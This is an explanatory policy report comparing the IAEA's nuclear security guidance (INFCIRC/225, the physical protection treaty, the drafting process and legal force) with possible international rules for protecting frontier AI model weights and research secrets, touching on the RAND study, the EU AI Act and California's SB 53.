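# The IAEA Nuclear Security Series as a model for protecting frontier AI models and research

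## What the IAEA's nuclear security guidance covers and why AI is compared with it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. It also advises states on how to stop people stealing nuclear material or sabotaging the sites that hold it. Since 2006 the agency has published this advice as the Nuclear Security Series, which now has more than 40 publications. The guidance is not binding, and anyone can download most of it. Each state keeps secret its description of the attackers it expects, the plans of its guarded sites and the findings of its inspectors.

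Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have a similar protection problem. They hold files and know-how that a thief could use to cause great harm. Publishing their defences in full would help such a thief, but people outside these companies have a stake in whether the defences work.

### Theft, sabotage and accidents

"Nuclear material" is a narrower term than "radioactive material". *Nuclear Security* (NPT Briefing Book, 2026) reprints the legal definition from a 1980 treaty, which covers plutonium, uranium-233, uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233, and uranium with its natural mix of isotopes, except as ore or ore residue. (Isotopes are versions of an element that differ in mass; enrichment raises the share of those that readily sustain a chain reaction.) The definition excludes plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, which engineers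 use as a heat source in spacecraft and which would make a poor bomb. The Nuclear Security Series also covers other radioactive material, such as hospital sources, but the comparison with AI rests mainly on material that could go into a weapon.

Theft from a nuclear site causes harm later and elsewhere, perhaps in another country, so the authorities have some time to find what was stolen, whereas sabotage causes harm immediately, at the site. The treaty's current wording, which the Centre for International Law reproduces in *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2019), defines sabotage as a deliberate act against a nuclear facility or nuclear material that could endanger people or the environment through radiation. When protection fails, states that have joined the amended treaty therefore have separate duties to locate and recover stolen material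 and to limit the radiological consequences of sabotage.

Theft and sabotage also tend to have different targets. Fresh highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation, and a person could carry it away. Spent reactor fuel is so radioactive that it would be very hard to carry off, but a saboteur might want to release that radioactivity. Searching bags at the exit may catch a thief, but it will not stop a saboteur from wrecking a cooling pump.

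Both dangers belong to nuclear *security*, which concerns malicious acts, whereas nuclear *safety* concerns accidents such as a burst pipe, a flood or a tired technician's mistake. The IAEA (2018) says its founding statute authorises it to set safety standards, which are meant to protect health and minimise danger to life and property. Safety and security often require the same measures, such as thick walls, but they can also conflict. For example, a door that should be locked against intruders may also be the quickest way out in a fire.

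*Safeguards* are different again, and confusing them with security causes problems when people compare AI with nuclear technology. The IAEA describes safeguards as technical measures through which it tries to verify independently that states are not misusing nuclear facilities or diverting material from peaceful uses. Safeguards are therefore aimed at states, whereas nuclear security relies on states to protect against terrorists, criminals and disloyal employees. States accept safeguards by signing agreements that let the agency check on them, but the treaty on physical protection has no provision for inspections, as NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit) points out. A call for an "IAEA for AI" could therefore refer to either of two very different institutions, of which the one modelled on security would be much less intrusive.

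### From a booklet to a treaty

The guidance began in 1972 as an IAEA booklet of expert recommendations on physical protection, meaning the measures that detect, delay and stop a thief or saboteur. In 1975 the agency issued a revised and expanded version as INFCIRC/225, a label it still uses. "INFCIRC" is short for "information circular", a numbered document that the agency sends to its members. *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists revisions in 1977, 1989, 1993, 1999 and 2011. The words "and Nuclear Facilities" entered the title only in 1999, although the 1977 text already had provisions on sabotage. INFCIRC/225 was the agency's main publication on nuclear security for nearly thirty years, according to Lackner's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*. A further revision is now under way.

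States were more cautious about binding law. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature on 3 March 1980 and entered into force on 8 February 1987. It requires parties to criminalize certain acts, including theft of nuclear material, to prosecute or extradite suspects, and to help one another recover stolen material. However, its rules on how to protect material covered only civilian material in international transport. NTI explains that the negotiating states chose this narrow scope because they regarded protection at home as a domestic matter. This left reactors, fuel plants and stores to the non-binding recommendations.

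The Amendment of 2005 closed most of that gap by extending the Convention to civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport, and to the sabotage of civilian facilities. NTI credits the attacks of 11 September 2001 with prompting the change. The ideas were probably older, since the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted the Amendment's twelve central principles that same month, according to Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). The Amendment entered into force only on 8 May 2016, because two thirds of the parties, or 102 states, first had to ratify it. The IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* counted 165 parties to the Convention in July 2025, of which 138 had also joined the Amendment. The other 27 have no duty under the Convention to protect material that never leaves their territory.

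The twelve Fundamental Principles are short, and most of the nuclear ideas that might carry over to AI are already in them.

| Principle | Who does what |
|---|---|
| A. Responsibility of the state | The state alone answers for its physical protection regime. |
| B. International transport | A state answers for material on the move until another state properly takes over. |
| C. Legislative and regulatory framework | The state sets requirements, authorises operators, inspects them and penalises breaches. |
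| D. Competent authority | The state gives a body the powers, skills and money to apply the rules, and keeps it independent of those who promote nuclear energy. |
| E. Licence holders | Operators and shippers carry the prime responsibility for putting protection into practice. |
| F. Security culture | Every organisation involved gives due priority to security culture. |
| G. Threat | The state bases protection on its current evaluation of the threat. |
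| H. Graded approach | The state fits its requirements to the threat, the nature and attractiveness of the material, and the harm that could follow. |
| I. Defence in depth | The state requires several layers of protection that an attacker would have to overcome or get round. |
| J. Quality assurance | Those responsible run programmes that give confidence that protection meets its requirements. |
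| K. Contingency plans | Licence holders and authorities prepare and rehearse their response to theft and sabotage. |
| L. Confidentiality | The state sets rules to protect information whose disclosure could compromise physical protection. |

These treaty obligations are loose. Parties must apply the principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", and none of the principles specifies a number of guards or the thickness of a wall. Under a separate article, the Convention does not require a state to provide information that would jeopardise its own security or the physical protection of its material and facilities. Under Principles G and L together, anyone can read that a state must evaluate the threat and base its protection on the result, but only a small circle reads the evaluation itself.

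### The four tiers of the Series

The IAEA launched the Nuclear Security Series in 2006 with four tiers of guidance, ranging from general aims to engineering detail. A regulator can follow the subject of physical protection through all four.

The top tier, the Fundamentals, contains No. 20, *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime*, whose main readers are senior decision-makers. The next tier, the Recommendations, sets out the measures that states should take. It includes No. 13, the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), which is the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225. No. 13 is only 57 pages long, and it lets national regulators prescribe particular measures, set a result that operators must achieve, or combine the two.

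Below the Recommendations are the Implementing Guides, which explain how to carry them out. The IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018), No. 27-G, is the lead guide for INFCIRC/225 and is 120 pages long. The lowest tier is Technical Guidance, which includes No. 40-T, a handbook on designing physical protection systems. A document's tier does not quite match its influence. Lackner reports that states generally treat No. 13 as the most authoritative document in the Series, even above No. 20, and that some cite it in their regulations and agreements.

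The tiers also let the IAEA update the lower publications more often, so it can cover a new kind of lock or sensor without changing the text on which national laws rely. One drawback of this stability is that No. 13 (INFCIRC/225) says little about computers. Lackner notes that it never uses the term "computer security" and mentions cyber attack in just two paragraphs. Nuclear regulators can find more in No. 17-T, a 140-page publication on computer security techniques for nuclear facilities. Guidance for AI would have to put computer security ahead of most physical protection, because a thief would most likely get in through a network. INFCIRC/225 is therefore more useful to AI as an example of how to organise protection than as a list of measures to copy.

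### Model weights and research secrets

A frontier AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers using huge quantities of text and other data until the model performs well. The finished numbers are called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights, suitable chips and a description of how the model's parts fit together can run it.

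RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied what it would take to protect the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, from theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, so much of the study is informed judgement, and the experts sometimes disagreed sharply. The study's argument for concentrating on weights is largely economic. A thief who has the weights pays to run the model but not to train it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes.

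A developer whose model is stolen loses its investment and its lead over competitors, which is reason enough for a company to protect it. Governments also worry about misuse, because a developer that serves its model over the internet can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts, but can do none of this with a stolen copy. RAND names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas where misuse could be serious. It also argues that companies must account for high-priority operations by foreign states, which discussions of commercial security often leave out.

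There is also little hope of recovering stolen weights. When plutonium is stolen, it is missing from storage, and the authorities may find and return it. Someone who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and the copy can spread to many places within hours. RAND knew of one leading model, perhaps two, that had already leaked and could not be recovered; it cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The duty to locate and recover stolen nuclear material has no good counterpart for weights, which makes prevention more important.

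Research secrets are the knowledge that goes into making a model: its architecture (the structure chosen before training begins), the training methods, the source code, the choice and preparation of data, and the results of experiments that rivals have not run. A thief who steals them still has to pay for a training run, but can use the knowledge for the next model as well as the present one, and can skip the developer's failed experiments. For a government worried about a rival state with plenty of chips, this could be the more damaging loss.

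Theft of research secrets is also harder to prevent than theft of weights. RAND left research secrets outside the scope of its study and explained why weights are easier to defend. Weights run to terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing when they are being copied out, and most staff who work with a model don't need to read the whole file. An architecture is a small amount of information that many researchers and engineers must know to do their jobs, and one of them could memorize it and leave. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer never had sole control of it.

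The comparison is imperfect even for weights. Plutonium can stay in a vault for years, but a commercial model has to stay online to serve customers. The Convention excludes military material, a line that would be difficult to draw for weights because a bank and an army can use the same file. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as some choose to do, guarding particular copies has no value, so a protection rule could apply only to models whose developers keep the weights private. Sabotage is possible in AI too, since an intruder might corrupt a model or wreck a training run, but RAND's study covered only theft, copying and mimicry.

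The nuclear arrangement is still worth examining because it addresses a difficulty similar to one that RAND describes in its introduction. AI companies work out their own threats and defences, and rightly so, because they could not responsibly share much of the detail. But if each company decides alone, one security team's odd view of the danger can have consequences far beyond the company. Nuclear states have dealt with their version of this problem by publishing the common requirements and withholding the details.

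To do the same for AI, states would have to agree on a public minimum of protection for frontier weights, and perhaps for some research, while each kept secret the attackers it had in mind and the defences at each site. The minimum would have to be specific enough that a careless company could fail it, and someone would have to check the secret part. States may be reluctant to agree, as they were with nuclear material. In 1980 they accepted binding rules on protection only for shipments between countries, and a treaty covering the material they kept at home did not come into force until 2016.

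## How states draft and approve the guidance

The recommendations are not binding, so they are easier to agree on than a treaty. The IAEA still wants its member states to accept them before it publishes, and it seeks their agreement through the Nuclear Security Guidance Committee. In *The International Benchmark for Nuclear Security*, the agency explains that it set up the committee in 2012, six years after the Series began, to bring in experts from member countries. By the committee's tenth anniversary, 60 countries had representatives on it.

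The committee meets twice a year in Vienna. Turnout is lower than membership. The *Chair's report* (2025) from the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an industry body that follows the committee's work, counted 74 participants from 49 countries and five international organisations at the June 2025 meeting. South Africa took a seat for the first time at that meeting. WNTI notes that any member state may join.

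Observers such as WNTI can attend and comment on drafts, but when an observer's comment conflicts with a state's, IAEA staff must give precedence to the state's. Observers may have more influence earlier, while experts are still writing the draft. WNTI's *RSS Summary Meeting Report* (2025) records that its chief executive chaired the revision of No. 14, the Recommendations on radioactive material, and attended an August 2025 drafting meeting as an international expert.

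The committee works by consensus. Members send in comments before each meeting, and an IAEA technical officer lists every comment in a table, noting how the agency dealt with it. Members then discuss any remaining disputes at the meeting. If they still cannot approve a draft, it goes back to an earlier stage or the project ends. Small matters can go through by "silent approval", in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects. The committee used this procedure in June 2025 for the plan to revise its information security guide.

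### The fourteen steps

The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) is the manual for drafting and approving the guidance. Work starts with a document profile, a short paper on why a text is needed, what it should cover and when each step should finish. The table lists the steps alongside the dates for Revision 6 of INFCIRC/225, which come from the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024).

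| Step | Who does what | Minimum time | Revision 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The technical officer writes the profile. | 1 month | Done |
| 2 | An internal IAEA committee reviews the profile. | 2 weeks | August 2024 |
| 3 | The guidance committee approves the profile. | 3 months | Late 2024 |
| 4 | The commission on safety standards receives the profile if the text affects safety. | None for security texts | No date |
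| 5 | Outside experts and IAEA staff write the draft. | 2 to 12 months | January 2025 to February 2027 |
| 6 | The internal committee reviews the draft. | 1 month | March 2027 |
| 7 | The guidance committee releases the draft to states. | 3 months | June 2027 |
| 8 | States comment, normally for 120 days. | 5 to 7 months | July to October 2027 |
| 9 | The technical officer answers the comments and revises the draft. | 1 month | November 2027 to February 2028 |
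| 10 | The internal committee and a standards specialist check the new draft. | 2 months | March 2028 |
| 11 | The guidance committee gives its final approval. | 2 months | June 2028 |
| 12 | The Deputy Director General decides whether to consult further; a publications committee establishes the text and editors prepare it. | 4 months | July to December 2028 |
| 13 | The Board of Governors approves certain texts. | 3.5 months | Safety texts only |
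| 14 | The IAEA publishes. | 1 month | Second quarter of 2029 |

The 120-day consultation is the main chance for governments without a seat on the committee to comment on a draft. The IAEA expects each state to consult its regulators, companies and other interested parties and send back one combined set of comments. It also expects states to raise all their concerns at this point. When the committee sees the draft again at step 11, members should only dispute how the agency handled comments it already had.

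The agency's five safety committees will also review Revision 6, so it will have more reviewers than most texts. The committees look for security measures that would make a site less safe. The Deputy Director General, who heads the department responsible for both safety and security, decides at step 12 whether such a text needs more consultation.

It is unclear whether the Board of Governors must also approve Recommendations. The 2020 manual sends them to the Board, but a footnote marks this as still to be confirmed. The Revision 6 timetable includes a Board step only for safety texts.

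The standards specialist's duties include rewording or deleting statements that could harm the IAEA politically or financially. That may be sensible for an agency that depends on its members, but it helps explain why the finished guidance can be bland.

The minimum times for a security text add up to just over two years if drafting takes two months, and nearly three years if it takes twelve. Revision 6 has 26 months for drafting alone.

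### Keeping secrets out of the draft

The process has no separate track for classified text. Drafters write for publication and leave the secret parts to each state, usually by referring to the design basis threat. This is the state's own secret description of the attackers an operator must be able to defeat, including their capabilities. Lackner, for example, proposes wording under which operators should protect digital systems against compromise "consistent with the Design Basis Threat".

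The IAEA partly restricts access to working papers. It posts profiles for security texts on a portal for committee members, but puts those for safety standards on an open website. It places the draft itself online for the 120-day comment period, then takes it down. The restrictions are fairly light, since the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI) lists committee papers in its own library, including a table of states' comments on one draft. Each state sends a single combined response, so it can first remove anything that an operator should not have put in writing.

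An AI body could copy this drafting procedure if its guidance stayed general. The Nuclear Security Series has no procedure for drafting a common technical text that is itself secret, such as one on how to defeat a known method of stealing model weights, so an AI body that wanted such a text would need a different procedure.

### Revision 6, from 2019 to 2029

States began to consider replacing Revision 5 in July 2019, when technical and legal experts met for three days. The committee then debated whether a review was appropriate and, as WNTI (2019) reported, asked members for their views on the agenda for a second meeting. A smaller group met in January 2020, and the second open meeting ran online from June to October. More than 100 people from over 60 states took part in the three meetings. At its session of 30 November to 3 December 2020, the committee recommended a "limited revision" of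 No. 13 and its two companion Recommendations.

Approving the profile took four more years, partly because of a parallel review of No. 20, the Fundamentals. In December 2022, experts decided to recommend revising that document as well. The IAEA chose to handle the four top-tier documents together, which should remove contradictions between them but may also delay all four until the slowest is ready.

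Drafting started close to schedule. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) lists expert meetings on No. 13 in April and May 2025, and another round followed in August. The committee set tentative dates of 1–5 June and 24–27 November for its 2026 meetings, but the draft is not due for approval until June 2027.

If the IAEA keeps to its timetable, Revision 6 will appear about eighteen years after Revision 5 and almost ten years after the review began. Earlier gaps between revisions ranged from two to twelve years.

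### How much to change

The IAEA wants Revision 6 to keep the structure and level of detail of Revision 5. Drafters are to fix inconsistent definitions and add limited material on subjects such as computer security, insiders and maintaining protection during a pandemic. Before changing a passage, they should consider whether its wording is already broad enough that the new material could go in a lower-tier publication instead.

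Lackner also favours limited changes to INFCIRC/225, mainly because national rules are slow to catch up with a new revision. Some agreements require states to follow every future revision, but others cite a particular one, and many national rules only draw on the document's principles. The more ambitious the revision, the longer those rules take to catch up, perhaps until the next one is already under way. Every state also has to agree to each change. Lackner would therefore concentrate on a few important additions, with computer security at the top, and avoid naming particular technologies, because the text has to last at least ten years and nobody can tell which technologies will matter most by then.

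Others want much more in the recommendations. In *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, written nearly a decade after Revision 5, Bunn, Holgate and colleagues called for programmes against insiders, regular peer reviews by foreign experts, and realistic tests in which mock attackers try to defeat a site's defences. They also wanted states to keep material usable in a bomb at as few places as possible, which no revision of INFCIRC/225 has covered. They accepted that the IAEA often puts such detail in lower tiers of guidance but thought these points too important to leave there.

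The best evidence for the view that the recommendations have fallen behind what states say they are willing to do is that many governments have already made stronger commitments elsewhere. More than 30 states have committed to periodic peer reviews, 27 have endorsed a statement on insider programmes, and over 20 have pledged to minimise civilian use of highly enriched uranium. However, states approve the guidance by consensus, so governments that declined to sign these commitments can object to the same words in a draft.

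The proposal most relevant to secrecy is a minimum threat that every country would have to guard against. Bunn and colleagues would include a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders able to work as more than one team, and the insider and outsiders working together. A public document would describe the attackers in outline, while each state kept their numbers and weapons secret. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) takes up the idea but places it lower in the series, in the Implementing Guides.

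NTI takes a position between the other two. It borrows much of Lackner's wording on computers and adds many of the duties that Bunn and colleagues wanted. It proposes that INFCIRC/225 define the results that protection must achieve and that lower tiers describe the methods. It warns that without enough detail, the recommendations would look "aspirational rather than practical".

All three papers call for stronger text on computer security. They differ over how many new duties to add to a document that every state must accept. The long gap between revisions is a reason to add more, since if Revision 6 lasts even the ten years that Lackner has in mind, a subject left out of it will have to wait until about 2040. But there is also a real risk that one or two governments would block a very ambitious draft, leaving everyone with the 2011 text.

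### What this pace would mean for AI

States began to review Revision 5 before GPT-4 existed, and GPT-4 will be about six years old when Revision 6 appears. Guidance on AI security could perhaps skip the long preliminary review, but it would still take about four and a half years if it moved from approved profile to publication as fast as Revision 6 is supposed to. If states approved a profile at the end of 2026, they could expect the finished text in the middle of 2031.

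Slow drafting would be tolerable for the general principles, which are that a state must assess the threat, the company that holds the weights has prime responsibility for protecting them, and more dangerous models need stronger protection. These are unlikely to go out of date in five years, or even in eighteen. But a list of attack methods or required defences could be obsolete before states had finished commenting on it.

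The obvious remedy is to let the top tier change slowly and put the technical material in annexes that experts can revise quickly, much as the nuclear Series does with its lower tiers. In the nearly fourteen years after Revision 5, the IAEA issued 29 new publications and seven revisions in the Series, and 22 of the publications either support No. 13 directly or cut across several subjects. In June 2025 the committee approved revising a technical guide on computer security in control systems to account for AI and cloud computing.

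Guidance in the lower tiers is faster to produce, but still slow. It goes through nearly the same steps, with the same committee and the same consultation. The committee was discussing an outline for guidance on trustworthiness checks in 2019, and in October 2024 the draft was still at step 11. The manual allows an addendum, in which states review only the added part, but the minimum times for an addendum still add up to more than two years.

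Urgency does not seem to speed up the process much either. In March 2026, four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU (2026) was still asking for an update on a review of nuclear security guidance for armed conflict and repeating its request for a paper on the subject.

An AI body could borrow the tiers, but it would need a faster procedure for the lower ones. A standing group of experts might draft an annex in a few months, followed by a short comment period, with silence counted as approval instead of a full meeting. The group could start from a draft standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's five levels of protection for model weights. Governments would have less control under this procedure, and AI developers, whose staff know most about the systems, would probably have more. WNTI's part in revising No. 14 suggests that industry experts can lead the drafting if states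 keep the final decision, although a shorter review would give states less time to catch a clause that favored the companies.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as a technical matter. INFCIRC/225 can keep its table of nuclear material categories in a text that is rarely revised because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not change from year to year. For AI models, the threshold for the strongest protection would have to change as capabilities and defences do. It would therefore belong in the annex that can be revised quickly, but it would also determine which companies faced the highest costs, and governments would be reluctant to leave that decision to experts.

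## Why the guidance does not bind states, and how it gains legal force

INFCIRC/225 is advice, which states are free to ignore even after agreeing on its text. It gains legal force only when a legislature, a regulator or a pair of governments writes it into a binding law, rule or agreement. For example, countries must meet it to buy uranium from Australia or reactor fuel from the United States, because the seller's government makes this a condition of the sale.

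### What "should" commits a state to

INFCIRC/225 consists of "recommended requirements". Under paragraph 1.11, states and their competent authorities (the government bodies that set and enforce security rules) are to consider these requirements, but no state has to adopt them. Because the recommendations are worded as requirements, a regulator can copy one into an operator's licence with little rewriting, and the operator must then obey it.

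Most of the recommendations use the word "should". An editorial note in the Series volume *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024) defines this as indicating good practice and an international consensus that states need to take the measure "or equivalent alternative measures". A regulator could therefore accept guards on constant watch instead of an alarmed fence, if they would detect an intruder as reliably. This is stronger than ordinary advice, because a state that takes neither the measure nor an equivalent omits something that governments agreed was necessary. But each state decides what counts as equivalent.

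People often call INFCIRC/225 a standard, but it also serves as guidance. Guidance helps someone decide what to do, while a standard is a fixed test that others can use to judge whether they have done it. A regulator uses INFCIRC/225 as guidance when consulting it to draft rules, and a supplier uses it as a standard when comparing a customer's protection with it before agreeing to a sale. Whether the law requires anyone to follow a document is a separate question from whether it is guidance or a standard. A company may follow a standard voluntarily, and a statute may make guidance mandatory.

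### How the safety standards differ

Article III.A.6 of the IAEA's Statute gives the agency its mandate to set safety standards. Tonhauser, who then headed the agency's nuclear and treaty law section, found in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting* (2009) that the Statute does not explicitly mention setting security standards. It mentions sabotage and forcible seizure only as dangers from which the IAEA must protect nuclear material in its own possession.

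The safety standards also have more political weight behind them. The 35-state Board of Governors approves the top two tiers, Safety Fundamentals and Safety Requirements, and the Director General issues the Safety Guides below them. In 2009, according to Tonhauser, security documents generally did not go to the Board.

The legal status of the safety standards is closer to that of the security guidance than their names suggest, because the standards do not bind states in general either. The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* explains that they bind the agency in its own operations and states in operations that the agency assists. Tonhauser describes a similar rule for security, under which projects that receive the agency's help must follow the relevant parts of INFCIRC/225. A country that builds a research reactor with IAEA assistance therefore has to follow both the safety standards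 and those parts of INFCIRC/225.

Other bodies have given some of the safety standards much wider force by basing their own rules on them. The agency's regulations for transporting radioactive material, for example, are the basis for United Nations recommendations on dangerous goods, international air and sea rules, and European agreements on road and rail freight.

### Testing the reasons for leaving it non-binding

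According to Lackner, the recommendations do not bind states mainly because each state is responsible for the security of its own nuclear material and so decides how to protect it. But this responsibility does not rule out a common duty. The amended Convention on physical protection places the whole responsibility on the state and still obliges its parties to apply twelve principles.

Sovereignty, too, only partly explains why the guidance does not bind states. The Statute requires the IAEA to respect states' sovereign rights, so its staff cannot impose security rules on an unwilling government. But governments can bind themselves by joining a treaty, so sovereignty does not explain their reluctance to make binding rules together.

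Secrecy is a better reason for keeping the guidance non-binding, though it applies mainly to inspection. States bound by a rule will want evidence that the others are following it, and that evidence might include guard numbers or the layout of a vault. But governments can limit who sees it. Under an arrangement between the United States and India on reprocessing spent fuel, American officials may visit listed plants, observe the perimeters and access points, and enter the central alarm stations. The two sides then write a confidential joint report. Everton, Bayer and Carlson (2010), in *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, cite this as an agreement that goes further than most. The arrangement suggests that a binding duty can coexist with secrecy, at least between two governments that want to trade.

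The most convincing reason the guidance is not binding is that governments agree more easily on advice than on obligations. The Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material took eleven years to enter into force, even though it contains principles rather than technical detail. A binding text as long as INFCIRC/225 would take longer to negotiate, and each revision might need a fresh round of ratifications. Regulators who set the results operators must achieve, but not the methods, would also resist a treaty that prescribed specific measures such as fences and locks.

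Tonhauser even argues that states sometimes adhere to non-binding texts better than to treaties. By early 2009, 94 states had made a political commitment to a code of conduct on radioactive sources that the IAEA's General Conference adopted in 2003. Over the same period, only 47 joined the Convention on physical protection and ten joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The comparison overstates the code's advantage because both conventions were years old by 2003 and many states had already joined. Everton and colleagues counted 143 parties to the physical protection treaty in May 2010. A government can also commit to a code by letter, while a treaty usually has to go through its parliament. The figures show that states commit to codes quickly, but they don't measure whether protection improves as a result.

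### The routes to legal force

The guidance gains legal force most directly through national law. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, writes that the "vast majority" of member states have adopted the Series' guidance for use in national regulations. He gives no count, and adoption can be loose. Many regulators told Lackner that they follow the "spirit" of INFCIRC/225 but not its exact wording, especially in countries with advanced nuclear industries. Hiroshima for Peace notes that after Revision 5 of INFCIRC/225 came out, countries tended to announce measures in line with it at the nuclear security summits, up to the last one in 2016.

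Supply agreements between two governments are stricter. All of Australia's uranium supply agreements require each party to apply INFCIRC/225 to the material covered, and the United States and Canada have similar provisions, according to Everton and colleagues, who worked for Australia's safeguards office. The drafters of Revision 5 kept the detail of Revision 4, even though it did not quite fit the new four-tier Series, because suppliers needed guidance precise enough to hold customers to under these agreements.

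If an agreement requires a state to follow every future revision of the guidance, a revision can also change the state's duties without a new treaty. INFCIRC/225 had long let states give weaker protection to material so radioactive that it would injure a thief. Revision 5 added that states should think carefully before doing so if they expect attackers who are willing to die. Everton and colleagues thought this small change might affect sites more than anything else in the revision, since some operators might have to move material into a higher category and rebuild their defences.

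The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body of exporting countries, makes the condition more general. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) reproduces the group's guidelines on behalf of 48 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China. Under the guidelines, nuclear materials and facilities on an agreed list should be protected consistently with INFCIRC/225, at a level agreed between the supplier and recipient. For enrichment plants, which could produce material for weapons, suppliers should also satisfy themselves that the recipient's security equals or exceeds their own.

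The Group's guidelines are not binding either. Each government puts them into its own law, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear exports, explains. So one non-binding text refers to another, and the legal force comes from the export licence.

Section 110.44 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations gives the IAEA's physical protection recommendations force in American law through *incorporation by reference*, a technique by which a rule gives legal force to an outside document without reprinting it. The version in FindLaw's *Physical security standards*, current to January 2025, requires recipient countries to provide protection "at least comparable" to the recommendations in Revision 5. Americans can find out what the law requires by buying the document from the IAEA or reading it at the NRC's library.

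Political pledges are weaker than any of these. At the 2014 summit in The Hague, 35 governments made a joint statement, and the Netherlands asked the IAEA to circulate it to all members. The agency did so as INFCIRC/869. As NTI's *Joint Statement on “Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation” (INFCIRC/869) Guide for Implementation* sets out, it contains four commitments:

- to subscribe to the Fundamentals, the top tier of the Series;
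- to "meet the intent" of the Recommendations, including INFCIRC/225, and of the code of conduct on radioactive sources;
- to keep improving through self-assessment and periodic peer reviews, and to act on what the reviewers recommend;
- to ensure that the people accountable for nuclear security are demonstrably competent.

The word "intent" allows countries to meet the same objectives by different means, but it also makes a breach hard to prove. The Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Certified Training* describes the subscribers as acting "at their own discretion". Jordan joined in 2015, India in 2016 and Switzerland in 2020. Russia and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, were not among the original 35 subscribers.

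Other governments can still ask subscribers how they are keeping the pledge. NTI suggests that subscribers publish their laws, redacted summaries of peer reviews, and a report on how their rules meet or exceed the IAEA's recommendations. A country could do all of this without revealing how it guards any particular site.

### An exporter's licence, step by step

Suppose an American company applies to the NRC for a licence to export reactor fuel to a foreign utility. The licence depends on several things, including physical protection, for which the procedure is roughly as follows.

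The utility's government first assures the United States in writing that the country's physical protection is at least comparable to Revision 5. Its rules need not copy the text. If its regulator sets results and lets operators choose the methods, those methods must protect the fuel about as well as the recommended ones would. The NRC then weighs the assurance against what American officials have learned from visits to the country, exchanges of information and other sources.

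The NRC's finding covers the whole country and remains open to review. If the NRC finds protection inadequate, the company cannot ship, though neither the company nor the utility has broken any rule. The utility's government can then tighten its regulations or look for another supplier. If that supplier's government belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, that government should ask for much the same protection.

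The condition in Section 110.44 works well for a rule that importing countries never agreed to be bound by, but it has gaps. A finding about a whole country may not reveal one badly run site, and the assurance comes from a government that wants the fuel. The condition applies only to importers, so a country with its own uranium and enrichment plants can ignore it. It also does not cover sites in the United States, where the NRC sets its own rules.

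The American rule names Revision 5, and under the general American rules on incorporation by reference, only the approved edition has legal force. The NRC will have to amend section 110.44 before the rule requires exporters to follow Revision 6. If the same utility also holds uranium under an agreement that follows the latest revision, it may have to satisfy both editions at once.

### Security duties for AI developers

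Europe and California both legally require AI developers to address security, and for a few months a US export rule did too. None of these rules can refer to an international text on protecting model weights, because states have not agreed on one. Some could incorporate such a text more easily than others.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose fines. The duty covers any model placed on the EU market, wherever its developer is based. The EU's leverage comes from controlling access to a large group of customers, whereas leverage in the nuclear case comes from controlling supply.

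The Act does not define "adequate". A code of practice published in July 2025 fills much of the gap for companies that sign it. A signatory states which attackers its security is meant to defeat, including insiders and outside groups not working for a state. It then adopts the measures listed in an appendix, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The allowance for alternatives closely matches the IAEA's definition of "should", but under the code the company, rather than a government, chooses the attackers. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must still satisfy the Act in some other way.

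The code largely sets its own standard. The Act also provides for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies will write later. A developer that follows one of these will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. An international text on AI security could gain legal force in Europe if those bodies copied from it.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework they write themselves. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased model weights against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Developers may leave out details that would endanger their security, so the public may not see the specific measures.

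SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, but it refers to these only in general terms. If states agreed on an AI counterpart to INFCIRC/225, developers would have to address it without any change to the law, but they would not have to meet it. A company could adopt two of its recommendations and explain why it had rejected the rest, and the statute sets no minimum level of protection.

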